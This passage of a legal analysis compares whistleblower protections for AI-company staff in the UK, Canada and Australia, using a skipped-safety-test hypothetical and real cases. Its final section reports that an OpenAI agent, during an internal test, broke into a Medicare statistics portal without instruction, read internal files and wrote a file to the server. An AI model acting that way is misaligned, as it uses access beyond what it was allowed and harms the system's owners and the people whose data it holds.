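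In November 2025, Dearden said that the review had made no formal recommendations but contained useful analysis. The review is good evidence of what troubles people who have used the system, but not of how common each problem is. The department did not verify what interviewees said. The evidence predates the *Right to Warn* letter, so the review could hardly reflect its complaints, though it does record that the technology sector has no specific prescribed person.

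### The October 2026 consultation

The government committed to exploring reform in its 2025 anti-corruption strategy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). It opened the consultation on 12 October 2026. HCR Law's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) lists ministers' reasons: the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowing, the success of American reward schemes, and a series of British scandals. Anyone can respond until 8 January 2027, and the government expects to reply later that year.

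The table shows how each proposal would apply to the evaluation example. The company broke a legal duty in variant A, only its own safety policy in variant B, and no rule in variant C.

| Proposal | What it could change for the researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Add AI risks to the list of wrongdoing | The disclosure could qualify more easily in B and C. In A it probably qualifies already |
| Protect more groups of people | Nothing, because the researcher is already a worker |
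| Drop the "substantially true" test for prescribed persons | An early report to an official would be safer in all three, if the disclosure qualifies |
| Protect disclosures to trade unions | The researcher could tell a union official in all three, if the disclosure qualifies |
| Offer a tool or a body to direct people to the right recipient | Less risk of choosing the wrong official |
| Require employers to have procedures | The company would have to assess the concern, though perhaps only if the disclosure qualifies |
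| Allow 14 days to apply for interim relief | More time after a dismissal, but the same test |
| Pay rewards for reporting economic crime | Money in A or B if the company committed such a crime, and none in C |

### AI risks and the list of wrongdoing

The government asks whether the existing categories cover AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. The law firm Howard Kennedy says in *Whistleblowing* that ministers might specifically add AI to the list of categories. Whether that would help in variant C depends on the wording.

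If Parliament protected information showing that an AI system "is likely to cause serious harm to the public", a researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent would be no better off than under the current law. If it instead protected information showing that a system "poses a serious risk to the public", the researcher could argue that a 2 per cent chance of thousands of deaths is already a serious risk. They would still need some evidence of the risk besides the missing test.

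A third version could cover the release of an AI system "without reasonable steps to assess its dangers". This fits the evaluation example best, because the researcher would only have to show that the company did not run tests that a careful developer would have run. It would also help in variant B, since a company's own policy is good evidence of what it considers reasonable.

Developers could fairly object that Parliament would be setting a standard for AI testing through employment law, without debating the standard itself. But the clause would only stop a company from punishing someone who reported that it had skipped the tests, and would not make skipping them unlawful. The health and safety category already protects reports of lawful conduct that endangers people.

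Adding national security and critical infrastructure would fill a clearer gap, because it would cover disclosures about a model that could bring down a payments system without endangering anyone's health. The change would not help an AISI tester whose disclosure would break the Official Secrets Act.

The government also asks about abuse of authority. A broad reading could cover a manager who overrides the company's safety policy, which would help in variant B. But ministers raised it alongside corruption and the misuse of public funds, so they may not have private companies' safety decisions in mind.

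Sayidali and colleagues, writing about a bill in the US Congress, argue that good whistleblower law is tailored to the industry it covers, which gives AI campaigners a reason to want AI-specific wording. The UK's law covers every industry, so the case for tailoring it is weaker than in a country that protects only reports of listed offences. Adding a short AI category to the existing ones would be a reasonable compromise, provided Parliament made clear that it did not narrow them.

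### Who would gain protection

The government is considering protection for charity trustees, non-executive directors, volunteers, job applicants outside the NHS and some self-employed people. Withers lists four factors that it considers relevant: how likely the person is to encounter wrongdoing, how important it is to the public that they report it, how vulnerable they are to retaliation, and whether they have other protections or ways to report. Its initial view is that volunteers may not meet these criteria but that some self-employed people have a stronger case.

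A self-employed consultant who tests models for several developers has a strong case on all four criteria. They may be the first outsider to see a dangerous result, the public has an obvious interest in hearing about it, and a developer could end their contract and their access to its models. They probably have no claim under current law if the developer is a client of their own business. A volunteer who tests a public chatbot at home has less to lose, because the company does not control their livelihood.

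Howard Kennedy points out that non-executive directors may have no protection if their company punishes them for scrutinising it, even though scrutiny is a key part of their job. At an AI company, they may be the only people outside management who can demand to see the test results.

The four factors fit job applicants less well. A researcher who applies to a rival developer has probably seen no wrongdoing there, so they might fail the first factor. But the main reason to protect applicants is that the rival could reject them because of what they reported at their last job. Ministers will miss this if they consider only what applicants see during recruitment.

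A separate consultation on employment status opened two days later. According to National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status*, the government does not propose to replace the categories of employee, worker and self-employed person. Extending whistleblowing protection to self-employed testers will probably require a change to the whistleblowing rules themselves.

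The government intends to keep the public interest test, though it may add examples to its guidance.

### Telling regulators and unions

The government may drop the "substantially true" test for reports to prescribed persons because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain, people who fear retaliation may not want to go to their employer first. A researcher who finds a test results folder empty could then write to the health secretary without first asking colleagues questions that might alert the managers who skipped the tests.

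Howard Kennedy warns that a lower threshold could bring regulators more speculative allegations. According to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026), the government acknowledges the risks, including the effect on employers' ability to manage disputes. Responding to a regulator can cost a company far more than handling an internal complaint. However, the worker would still have to make a qualifying disclosure, and prescribed persons do not have to investigate every report. The case for dropping the test seems stronger where a regulator can check the facts more easily than the worker can. Dropping it would not help someone who writes to AISI unless ministers also made AISI a prescribed person.

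UK law normally treats telling a trade union official as a wider disclosure, but the government is considering a separate route for unions. An official is unlikely to know what a biological weapons test involves, but could help the researcher decide whom to tell or raise the matter without naming the researcher.

### Finding the right official

The government would prefer an AI-assisted tool to help people choose among the prescribed persons. Such a tool could also help workers legally, because its advice, even if wrong, would be good evidence that a researcher reasonably believed the danger they reported fell within the recipient's remit. A researcher using the tool would do better to describe the problem in general terms than to paste in confidential test records.

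The other option is a government body that receives disclosures and passes them on. Workers would no longer have to choose where to report, as long as the law protected both the original disclosure and the forwarded one. But a body that only forwards reports would still have no obvious place to send concerns about AI safety. The government has also asked about an independent body to help workers through the process, though it doesn't think one is necessary.

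### A duty on employers

A new duty on employers would do the most to make companies act on whistleblowers' disclosures. Employers would need effective whistleblowing procedures, a policy that explains those procedures, and a way to follow up disclosures. The duty would apply to all public employers and to private employers with at least 50 employees, possibly except financial firms that already have their own rules. A government body could enforce it with civil penalties. The alternative is to publish better guidance.

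Ministers could copy Ireland's rules, which require secure and confidential channels, deadlines for replying to the whistleblower, and an impartial person to manage each case. Or they could adopt something closer to the looser rules for British financial firms. The Irish rules are better for AI staff, because a researcher could point to a missed deadline instead of arguing about whether the company had taken them seriously. But the rules would not meet the *Right to Warn* letter's request for a verifiably anonymous channel if the person managing the case knew the researcher's name.

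In the evaluation example, the person managing the case could ask for the test logs and quickly find that there were none. The company would then have to decide what action to take, if any. If a London subsidiary received the report but its American parent controlled the release, the subsidiary's staff might be able to do no more than email the parent. A subsidiary with 40 employees might be exempt from the duty unless the law counted the whole group's staff.

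In 2025, the House of Lords amended the Employment Rights Bill to place a similar duty on employers of 50 or more staff, who would have had to take reasonable steps to investigate disclosures. The change also widened the circumstances in which a whistleblower's dismissal would be unfair. An open letter published by the Whistleblowing International Network (2025) urged the government to accept the change as a first step, but the investigation duty did not become law. Under the current, milder proposal, employers would have to take proportionate steps to assess whether a disclosure has merit, but would not have to investigate each one formally.

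### Rewards from the Serious Fraud Office

According to Pinsent Masons, a review of fraud law by the barrister Jonathan Fisher recommended that the government consult on paying whistleblowers, which the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) had long wanted. The SFO investigates and prosecutes major economic crime.

To earn a reward, a person would have to provide significant and original information that led to a company's conviction or to a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend charges while the company meets agreed conditions. The SFO would pay the person a percentage of the company's penalty once any appeals had ended. VWV's *The Government Is Consulting On Changes To Whistleblowing Protections* (2026) notes that recipients would not have to be workers. They could also live abroad, so a Briton in San Francisco with no claim under British employment law might still get a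 reward.

HCR Law says that comparable schemes typically pay between 10 and 30 per cent. If the developer were fined £50 million for fraudulently telling customers that it had run the tests, a reward in that range would be £5 million to £15 million, far more than a tribunal is likely to award for lost pay. If the developer had said nothing to anyone about the tests, the researcher in variant C would get no reward, however dangerous the model was.

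Macfarlanes' *Government launches most significant review of whistleblowing framework in over 25 years* (2026) says the scheme might exclude people who have a legal duty to report, share the blame, or got their information dishonestly. The SFO might also consider whether a worker used the company's internal channels. Without such a rule, staff would have less reason to tell the company about a false statement while it could still correct it. Two proposed offences, knowingly making a false report under the scheme and harassing someone who uses it, are meant to deter abuse from either side.

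A reward could arrive years after the whistleblower loses their salary. Freshfields summarises a report which found that rewards are not enough without safeguards against retaliation and financial loss. The longer deadline for interim relief would help only a little, because the test for granting it would not change.

### An Office of the Whistleblower

Some reformers want an independent public body to oversee whistleblowing. In 2022 Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a bill for an Office of the Whistleblower that would set standards for handling cases, direct investigations and order redress for people who had suffered retaliation. The bill would also have repealed PIDA. Mary Robinson, a Conservative MP, proposed a similar bill in the Commons that year, but neither became law.

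Supporters of reform want someone to investigate whether the whistleblower is right. According to written evidence published by UK Parliament, attention should shift from the whistleblower to the concern so that the whistleblower can return to work, and employment tribunals are a poor place to examine such concerns. The argument about tribunals is strong for AI staff because a tribunal would not ask anyone to test the model.

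An office would need a great deal of expertise to do better, because it might receive reports about hospital care, tax fraud and biological weapons tests in the same week. JD Supra, discussing an earlier proposal, singled out the commitment to investigate every disclosure as needing more detail. The office could borrow specialists from regulators, but then it would duplicate some of their work, and for AI safety it would probably have to borrow them from AISI. It would also need the legal power, which AISI lacks, to demand a developer's records.

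Protect prefers to put duties on employers. The employer already has the records and can withdraw a model the same day, and a legal duty would reach thousands of workplaces that a central office would never visit. But the people receiving the report may have approved the wrongdoing. Parliament could adopt both proposals, with an office enforcing the duty and taking over cases in which the employer cannot credibly assess itself. If Parliament will pass only one, the employer duty would probably help more workers, but an office with technical staff and powers to obtain evidence would do more for a researcher whose managers skipped the tests.

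### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, consider a dedicated AI body that would receive and investigate reports of companies breaking AI regulations, and offer whistleblowers protection or money. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, recording details such as the whistleblower's motives, the order in which they told people, and what happened to them.

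Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that reflects cases with missing evidence. At least 87 per cent seemed to have a moral motive, while money partly motivated 27 per cent, though rewards were rarely available. Half first reported to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80 per cent did so in their last report. This fits the case for both employer duties and an outside body, because many people turn to outsiders only after trying to raise the matter internally.

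Beri and Baker recommend rewards of perhaps 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty, protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting, enough staff to process reports, and advice for people who are unsure whether to come forward.

The authors acknowledge that their sample is small, favours famous cases and includes only people whose reports succeeded. It can't show what makes someone speak up, because it includes no one who stayed silent for comparison. Only 13 per cent sought anonymity, but people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous, so this is weak evidence of how many AI workers would want it. The figure for money represents eight people out of 30, so even if the lists were a fair cross-section of whistleblowers, the true share could plausibly be from about 14 to 44 per cent.

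The cases also date from 1978 to 2020, and 73 per cent were American. They are better evidence about how organisations treat whistleblowers than about how an AI office would perform. The finding on retaliation supports stronger protection, but the case for rewards rests more on the economic research and foreign schemes that Beri and Baker cite.

Their proposal also depends on there being AI regulations to enforce. The office would pay whistleblowers a share of penalties, but the UK has few rules for frontier AI that carry penalties. The office might reward the researcher in variant A, depending on which duty the company broke. In variants B and C there would normally be no penalty to share, so Parliament would have to fund rewards another way or give the office the power to investigate dangers even when no rule has been broken.

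## Canada: protection scattered across criminal, labour and provincial law

A safety researcher at a private company in Toronto has no general whistleblower statute to rely on. Canada's constitution leaves most employment law to the provinces, and Parliament regulates employment only in certain industries, such as banking, airlines and telecommunications. Parliament has still protected AI developers' staff indirectly, by making retaliation a crime and by adding whistleblower clauses to federal statutes on other subjects. Some provinces have also added rules.

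| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal Code, section 425.1 | Employees | A past or current offence by the employer or its staff | Anyone whose job includes enforcing the law |
| Federal privacy statute (PIPEDA) | Employees and contractors | An actual or intended breach of its privacy rules | The Privacy Commissioner |
| Competition Act | Employees and contractors | An actual or intended offence under that Act | The Commissioner of Competition |
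| Ontario Securities Act | Employees | A breach of Ontario securities law, including one about to happen | The employer, the securities regulator or the police |
| Saskatchewan employment law | Employees in the province | Activity that is, or is likely to result in, an offence | Law enforcers or the employee's superiors |
| New Brunswick employment law | Employees in the province | The employer's alleged breach of any federal or provincial Act | No particular recipient |
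| Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act | Federal public servants | Wrongdoing connected with the public sector, including some dangers to life | A superior, a designated officer or the Integrity Commissioner |

For private-sector staff, the statutes in the table protect only reports of illegal conduct.

### Retaliation as a crime

Section 425.1 of the *Criminal Code* (Justice Canada, 1985) makes it a crime for an employer to dismiss, demote or otherwise harm an employee's position to stop them reporting an offence to someone who enforces the law, or to punish them for reporting one. Threatening to do so is also a crime, so a manager who says "Talk to the police and you're fired" may already have committed it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

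According to *New Criminal Code Provisions Provide Whistleblower Protection To Employees* (Portas, 2005), the section took effect in September 2004 as part of a bill on capital markets fraud. It suits an accountant with evidence of fraud much better than a researcher worried about a model. The reported offence can be against any federal or provincial law, and the employee only has to believe that it happened. But the employer or its officers, employees or directors must have committed the offence already or be committing it now. A researcher who reports only to her manager is not covered unless the manager retaliates to stop her going to the authorities.

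A prosecutor also has to prove the employer's intention beyond reasonable doubt, and the section provides no compensation for the employee.

### Privacy, competition and securities law

The clauses in PIPEDA and the Competition Act are wider in one respect, because they cover breaches that someone intends to commit. An engineer could tell the Privacy Commissioner that her company plans to train a model on medical records without consent. The clauses also protect employees who refuse to take part in a breach. Bill C-36, a privacy bill, would replace the part of PIPEDA that contains its clause. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-36 And The Workplace* (2026) reports that the bill was still at second reading in the House of Commons on 16 November.

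The Competition Act matters to AI staff mainly because it makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly mislead the public in a material way to promote a product. An employee could report a company that advertised safety tests it had never run.

Ontario's securities law covers false statements to investors and, unusually, protects internal reports as well as external ones. The Ontario Securities Commission pays whistleblowers 5 to 15 per cent of the penalties, up to C$5 million, in cases worth at least C$1 million. Neither this scheme nor the one the UK is considering rewards people for reporting a danger that involves no financial misconduct.

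### Linda Merk and reporting "up the ladder"

The leading case on internal reporting is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Merk v. International Association of Bridge, Structural, Ornamental and Reinforcing Iron Workers* (2005). Linda Merk, the bookkeeper of a union branch in Saskatchewan, noticed that its business manager was taking advances for his expenses and then charging the same expenses to the union's credit card. The international union's investigator thought the only problem was that the branch's by-laws did not specifically forbid claiming twice, a view the trial judge later called "ridiculous."

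Merk wrote to the international union's president in October 2001, and the branch dismissed her about two weeks later, citing her letter as a reason. She prosecuted the branch herself under provincial labour law, which protected employees who reported an offence to a "lawful authority". The trial judge was sure the branch had dismissed Merk for complaining, but thought a "lawful authority" had to be someone with legal power to investigate offences, so she acquitted the branch.

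The Supreme Court disagreed by six judges to one and entered a conviction. The majority held that a "lawful authority" could be anyone inside the organisation with power over the wrongdoer or the wrongdoing. Employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty, and Canadian courts and labour arbitrators generally expect them to try to resolve a problem internally before making it public. The lower courts' reading would have protected an employee who went straight to the police but not one who told the boss first. Justice Deschamps, dissenting, thought the legislature had chosen to protect only external reports and that the court should not second-guess that choice. By the time the court ruled, Saskatchewan had amended the law to expressly cover reports to supervisors, and its current employment statute keeps that rule.

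*Merk* does not help a Toronto employee who wants to rely on a statute. Ontario's employment standards law mainly protects people who assert their own rights under it, such as overtime pay. In *Merk*, the court also said that section 425.1 is much more explicit than the Saskatchewan law in limiting protection to reports made to law enforcers.

The court's account of the duty of loyalty is more useful, because that duty applies across the country. Employees can report a problem outside the organisation if the employer does not fix it, and may be justified in going directly to the police if, for example, they fear that the employer will destroy evidence. In *Fraser* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted that public servants may also criticise lawful government policies that endanger life, health or safety. An AI researcher could argue for the same exception in the private sector, since the court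 said in *Merk* that private-sector cases involve the same need to balance loyalty against the public interest. But a 1997 study quoted in *Merk* found no reported judgments applying these principles to non-unionised employees who sued for wrongful dismissal, and most AI researchers have no union.

In most of Canada, a private employer can dismiss a non-unionised employee without a good reason if it gives reasonable notice or pay in place of notice. Even a researcher found not to have breached the duty of loyalty is therefore usually entitled only to notice pay, perhaps with extra damages if the employer behaved badly, and not to their job back.

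### Public servants

Federal public servants have their own statute, the Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act. According to Legal Line, a legal information service, it forbids reprisals against them and created an Integrity Commissioner to investigate. The Act covers acts or omissions that create a "substantial and specific danger" to life, health or safety, whether or not they break another law. It also allows disclosure to the public if the danger is imminent and there is no time to use the official channels.

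This Act covers only wrongdoing that is in the public sector or relates to it. A government scientist could rely on it to report that a department was using an untested model to advise patients, but would have difficulty using it to report that a private developer had skipped its tests.

The Act has a poor reputation. Employees cannot take a reprisal complaint directly to the specialist tribunal, and the Commissioner has referred few complaints to it. In 2017, a House of Commons committee recommended extensive changes, including making the employer prove that its action was not a reprisal. Bill C-290, a backbench bill to strengthen the Act, passed the Commons in January 2024 but died in the Senate a year later when the parliamentary session ended. The bill would not have protected employees of private AI companies.

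### The AI law that Canada did not pass

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) might have done more for AI staff than any of these reforms, although it was not a whistleblower law. It was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm, monitor whether their measures worked, keep records, and tell a minister if a system caused or was likely to cause material harm. The government later proposed extending duties to general-purpose models.

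Breaking these rules would have been an offence, so section 425.1 could have protected an employee who reported a violation to the officials enforcing the rules. But AIDA died with the rest of the bill in January 2025.

Nothing equivalent has replaced AIDA. The government published a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* describes the strategy's approach as targeted legislation rather than a single AI law, and Mondaq's *AI For All* notes that the strategy creates no new employment law obligations. Bill C-36, the federal privacy reform bill, contains no AI-specific legislation like AIDA, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*.

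The nearest substitute is the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced on 10 June, which would regulate social media and some chatbots. Operators would have to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, including content that gives someone the expertise to commit terrorism. They would also have to send their own risk assessment to a new Digital Safety Commission. A company would find it hard to claim that its measures against biological terrorism were adequate if it had never tested whether its chatbot could help with an attack.

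Employees in Canada could report such failures to the Commission and ask it to keep their identity secret. A Commission official who revealed it could be fined up to C$5,000 for a first offence. However, an employer might still guess who made the report, and the bill's table of provisions lists no ban on retaliation by employers.

Section 425.1 might not fill that gap, because under the bill a company that fails to take adequate measures commits a "violation", which carries a financial penalty, and not necessarily an "offence". Lying to the Commission would be an offence, so an employee who told the authorities that the company had invented its test results would have much clearer protection than one who reported that it had run no tests. Adding a ban on retaliation like the one in PIPEDA would be an easy way to improve the bill.

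### The skipped tests in Toronto

Suppose the researcher in the evaluation example works in Toronto instead of London, and Bill C-34 is not yet law.

In variant A, the company broke a legal duty, but the researcher's protection depends on which duty. If skipping the tests was an offence, section 425.1 covers a report to the police or a regulator. If the company only broke a contract with a customer, the section does not apply, though a broken contract could be enough in the UK. The researcher could tell the Privacy Commissioner if the tests were needed to protect personal data.

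In variant B, the company broke only its own safety policy. If it promoted the model by knowingly or recklessly making a false public claim that it had run the tests, the researcher's best route is the Competition Act. If it misled investors, the researcher could go to the Ontario Securities Commission. If it said nothing about the tests, only the common law is likely to help.

Variant C is harder still, because almost every Canadian protection for private-sector staff requires a breach of the law. The researcher might allege common nuisance, a crime that covers anyone who fails to discharge a legal duty and so endangers the public. In *Thornton*, the courts upheld the conviction of a man who donated blood knowing that he had HIV, although screening caught it and nobody was infected. Ontario's Court of Appeal thought that even a slight risk could endanger the public if the potential harm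 was grave enough. This reasoning would help someone who fears a small chance of mass deaths, but applying it to an untested AI model would be a big step.

The researcher would not have to prove that the company had committed this crime, because section 425.1 depends on what the employee believes. But they would have to report it to a law enforcer, and then persuade a prosecutor to act if the company retaliated. A researcher in variant C would be unwise to rely on section 425.1.

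### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police. OpenAI had identified the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI confirmed it had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The company decided that the case did not meet its threshold, an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and banned the account instead.

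The role of individual employees is less certain. *OpenAI didn't contact police despite employees flagging mass shooter's concerning chatbot interactions* (Fox News, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that about a dozen employees knew of the conversations and some wanted to go to the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia has also sued the company in California for failing to warn police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

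Suppose one of those employees had called the RCMP in June 2025 and OpenAI had dismissed them for it. If they worked in San Francisco, Canadian law would probably not have applied to the dismissal. Even if they worked in Toronto, section 425.1 would probably not have protected them. The section covers reports to the RCMP, but the danger came from a user, not from the employer or its staff, and the attack had not happened yet.

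Canadian law imposes no general duty to report a planned crime, so an employee who argued that OpenAI was committing an offence by staying silent would have been wrong. Section 425.1 might still protect someone who sincerely made that mistake, in which case an employee who understood the law would have less protection than one who didn't. Internet services must, however, report child sexual abuse material to the authorities. A company that knowingly failed to do so could be committing an offence, and section 425.1 would cover an employee who told the police.

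Saskatchewan's wording fits Tumbler Ridge much better because it covers "any activity" likely to result in an offence and is not expressly limited to the employer's activity. An employee in Saskatchewan who told the police about a user's apparent plan to shoot people could have a good claim, although the company would argue that violent conversations did not make an attack likely.

The Toronto employee's case would depend on the duty of loyalty. They could argue that colleagues had already raised the matter internally, that the company had refused to act, and that lives were at risk. This is a strong argument, but they would probably recover only notice pay. They would also have to explain why they gave the police a user's private conversations. PIPEDA lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not expressly protect an employee who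 does so against the company's wishes.

Bill C-34 would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expressed an intention to kill someone and direct them to crisis services with human staff. The operator would have to tell the Commission what criteria, if any, it used for notifying the police, but would not have to notify them in any particular case. An employee in Canada could therefore report in confidence that the chatbot had failed to interrupt the user, but there might be no breach to report if the company had only decided not to call the police.

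## Australia: company and public-sector whistleblower laws

Australia has separate federal whistleblower laws for companies and the public sector. Part 9.4AAA of the *Corporations Act 2001* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) took its present form in 2019 and covers most of the private sector. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 (PID Act) covers federal public servants and some contractors' staff. An AI developer's employees would mostly rely on the Corporations Act. Its wording on danger suits AI better than the wording of the UK or Canadian laws, but it protects disclosures to very few officials.

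### Who counts as a whistleblower

The Corporations Act protects people who have, or once had, a listed connection with a "regulated entity". Australian companies are regulated entities. On the Act's wording, foreign corporations are too, so an American developer could qualify along with its Australian subsidiary. Partnerships, sole traders and unincorporated associations are not regulated entities, according to *Statutory review of Australia's whistleblower laws* (2026), a briefing by Mallesons, a law firm that advises companies.

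The qualifying connections cover many more people than the UK's "worker". They include company officers (and therefore non-executive directors), employees, suppliers, whether paid or unpaid, suppliers' staff, and the relatives of all these people. An outside tester who finds that a developer released a model too early is therefore much better protected than in the UK, where she might have no claim against the developer.

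The Act also forbids retaliation by anyone, not only by the whistleblower's employer. The tester can claim against the developer if it cuts off her access to its models because she reported it, and against her own firm if it dismisses her to keep the contract. The wording may also help a researcher whom a rival developer refuses to hire because of a report about their last employer. UK law offers no protection in that situation.

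### Misconduct and personal grievances

A whistleblower needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" that their information concerns "misconduct, or an improper state of affairs or circumstances" at the company or a related one. The Act defines misconduct to include negligence and breach of duty but doesn't define an improper state of affairs.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, reads the phrase broadly. Its draft guidance to employers, *Attachment to CP 321* (2019), gives as examples unethical practices, conduct that may cause harm, and conduct that the company's own standards prohibit. The last example describes variant B, in which the developer broke only its published safety policy. A researcher in Sydney could report that breach without connecting it to a legal duty or a danger, as one in London would have to. Under the final guidance, reportable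 conduct still need not break a law, as Mallesons' *ASIC gives guidance on whistleblower policies* confirms, but ASIC's guidance doesn't bind a court.

The Act excludes personal work-related grievances, such as a complaint about a missed promotion, but it still protects a disclosure made alongside one. If the researcher complains in one email about the skipped tests and about losing their place on the safety team, the Act protects the part about the tests. Employers find such mixed complaints hard to sort. Mallesons cites Griffith University research suggesting that about 70 per cent of disclosures involve integrity issues, and that more than half of those also involve workplace issues.

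### Danger to the public

Section 1317AA(5) then lists particular kinds of conduct that a whistleblower may report. Most are breaches of law, either contraventions of various company and financial statutes or any other federal offence that carries at least 12 months in prison. But paragraph (e) covers conduct that "represents a danger to the public or the financial system".

This very probably covers variant C, in which the developer broke no rule. The preceding paragraphs already cover breaches of law, so this one would add little if it also required a breach. ASIC took the same view in its draft guidance, stating that information about a significant risk to public safety qualifies "even if it does not involve a breach of a particular law".

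The paragraph also omits the word "likely", which causes the worst problem with UK law. A researcher needs reasonable grounds to suspect that releasing the model was dangerous, but does not have to believe that it will probably harm anyone. A 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills thousands of people fits the ordinary meaning of danger.

The company could still point out that ASIC wrote of a "significant" risk, and argue that any danger comes from the criminal who misuses the model rather than from the company's conduct. As in the UK, the researcher would also need some evidence of danger besides the missing test, because ASIC doubts that a bare allegation provides reasonable grounds for suspicion. Mallesons complains that judges have given the 2019 reforms little substantive consideration, so the researcher could not rely on a settled reading of the paragraph.

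Paragraph (e) also requires that the company has already "engaged in" the dangerous conduct. Before the launch, the researcher might have only a plan to report under that paragraph, and would do better to describe the missing tests as an improper state of affairs.

### Whom they may tell

To be protected when reporting inside the company, a whistleblower must tell an officer, a senior manager, an auditor, an actuary or someone the company has authorised to receive disclosures. People in these roles at a related company also qualify, except for authorised recipients, so a researcher in Sydney can write to a director of the American parent. A team leader who is not a senior manager may not qualify, so someone who raises a problem with their immediate boss first, as most people would, might not be protected.

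The only regulators that can receive protected reports are ASIC and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers. The government can add others, but Mallesons notes that it never has. The Corporations Act therefore doesn't protect an employee who reports a price-fixing cartel to the competition regulator, or one who reports the skipped tests to Australia's AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026.

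Whistleblowers can also share information with a lawyer to get advice on how these rules apply to them, even if the information meets none of the tests above.

Whistleblowers can stay anonymous throughout. Anyone who learns a whistleblower's identity from a disclosure and reveals it without authority commits an offence. ASIC surveyed 134 companies about the year to June 2025 and found that over half of the disclosures they received were anonymous. This protection comes close to the anonymous channel that the *Right to Warn* letter requested, but it works less well in a small team. If only four people knew that nobody had run the biological weapons tests, the company could easily work out who made the disclosure.

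### Journalists and members of parliament

The Act gives whistleblowers two ways to disclose information to a journalist or a member of a federal, state or territory parliament. Both require the whistleblower to report to ASIC or APRA first, and an internal report does not meet this requirement.

To make a "public interest disclosure", the whistleblower must wait at least 90 days after telling the regulator. They must then have no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone is dealing with the problem, so a slow investigation by the regulator may block this route until it ends. They must also have reasonable grounds to think that going public is in the public interest, give the regulator written notice, and reveal no more than the recipient needs to understand the misconduct.

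An "emergency disclosure" has no waiting period, but the information must concern a "substantial and imminent danger" to health, safety or the natural environment. The researcher could argue that the danger began when the company released the model, even if an attack may never come. The company would reply that a 2 per cent chance of an attack at some unknown date is not imminent. A model that could bring down a payments system might not qualify, because the emergency provision, unlike paragraph (e), doesn't mention the financial system.

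Neither route covers an open letter or a post on the researcher's own social media account. Unlike the UK's rules on wider disclosures, the Australian rules make no exception for someone who had good reason to avoid the official channels.

### Retaliation and remedies

In principle, whistleblowers can win a retaliation claim more easily under Australian law than under UK law. The disclosure only has to be part of the reason for the retaliation, even in a dismissal case. Once the claimant points to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility that they suffered a detriment, the employer has to disprove the claim. Retaliation is a crime, and in a civil claim the court can order compensation, an apology or reinstatement. A claimant who loses does not normally pay the other side's costs.

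The claimant may still have to prove that the disclosure qualified for protection. Parliament eased that burden for tax whistleblowers in 2024, but not for corporate whistleblowers.

A person who makes a qualifying disclosure is also immune from civil liability for making it and, unlike in the UK, from criminal liability. The company can't enforce a confidentiality agreement against them.

### The Medicare portal

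Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 September, the company emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

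At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the government might never have discovered the breach without the email. Any warning during those 29 days would therefore probably have had to come from inside OpenAI.

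Suppose an engineer at OpenAI's Australian subsidiary had learned of the breach on 12 August and thought the government should know at once. The engineer would be an eligible whistleblower, and the Act covers misconduct by a related company, such as the American parent. They could describe the breach as a possible crime. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that a government taskforce would consider whether it was one. But computer offences generally require a person to intend the intrusion, and OpenAI says its agent did things nobody intended. Reporting negligence, or describing an unreported break-in as an improper state of affairs, would be safer. The danger paragraph would be a stronger basis if the engineer explained that the agent attacked a government system without anyone telling it to, rather than mentioning only the statistics.

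The choice of official is harder. The table assumes that the information qualifies.

| Recipient | Protected under the Corporations Act on 12 August? |
| --- | --- |
| A director or senior manager of OpenAI | Yes |
| ASIC or APRA | Yes |
| Services Australia | No |
| The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security | No |
| The AI Safety Institute | No |
| The minister responsible, any other member of parliament, or a journalist | No. From 10 November if the engineer had told ASIC or APRA on 12 August, or sooner in an emergency |

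The engineer could therefore have told an official 29 days before OpenAI did, but only one at the corporate or banking regulator. They could not safely have emailed the same information to the inbox OpenAI later used. The emergency route would probably have been unavailable because nobody's health or safety was in imminent danger, and the 90-day route would have opened two months after the government found out.

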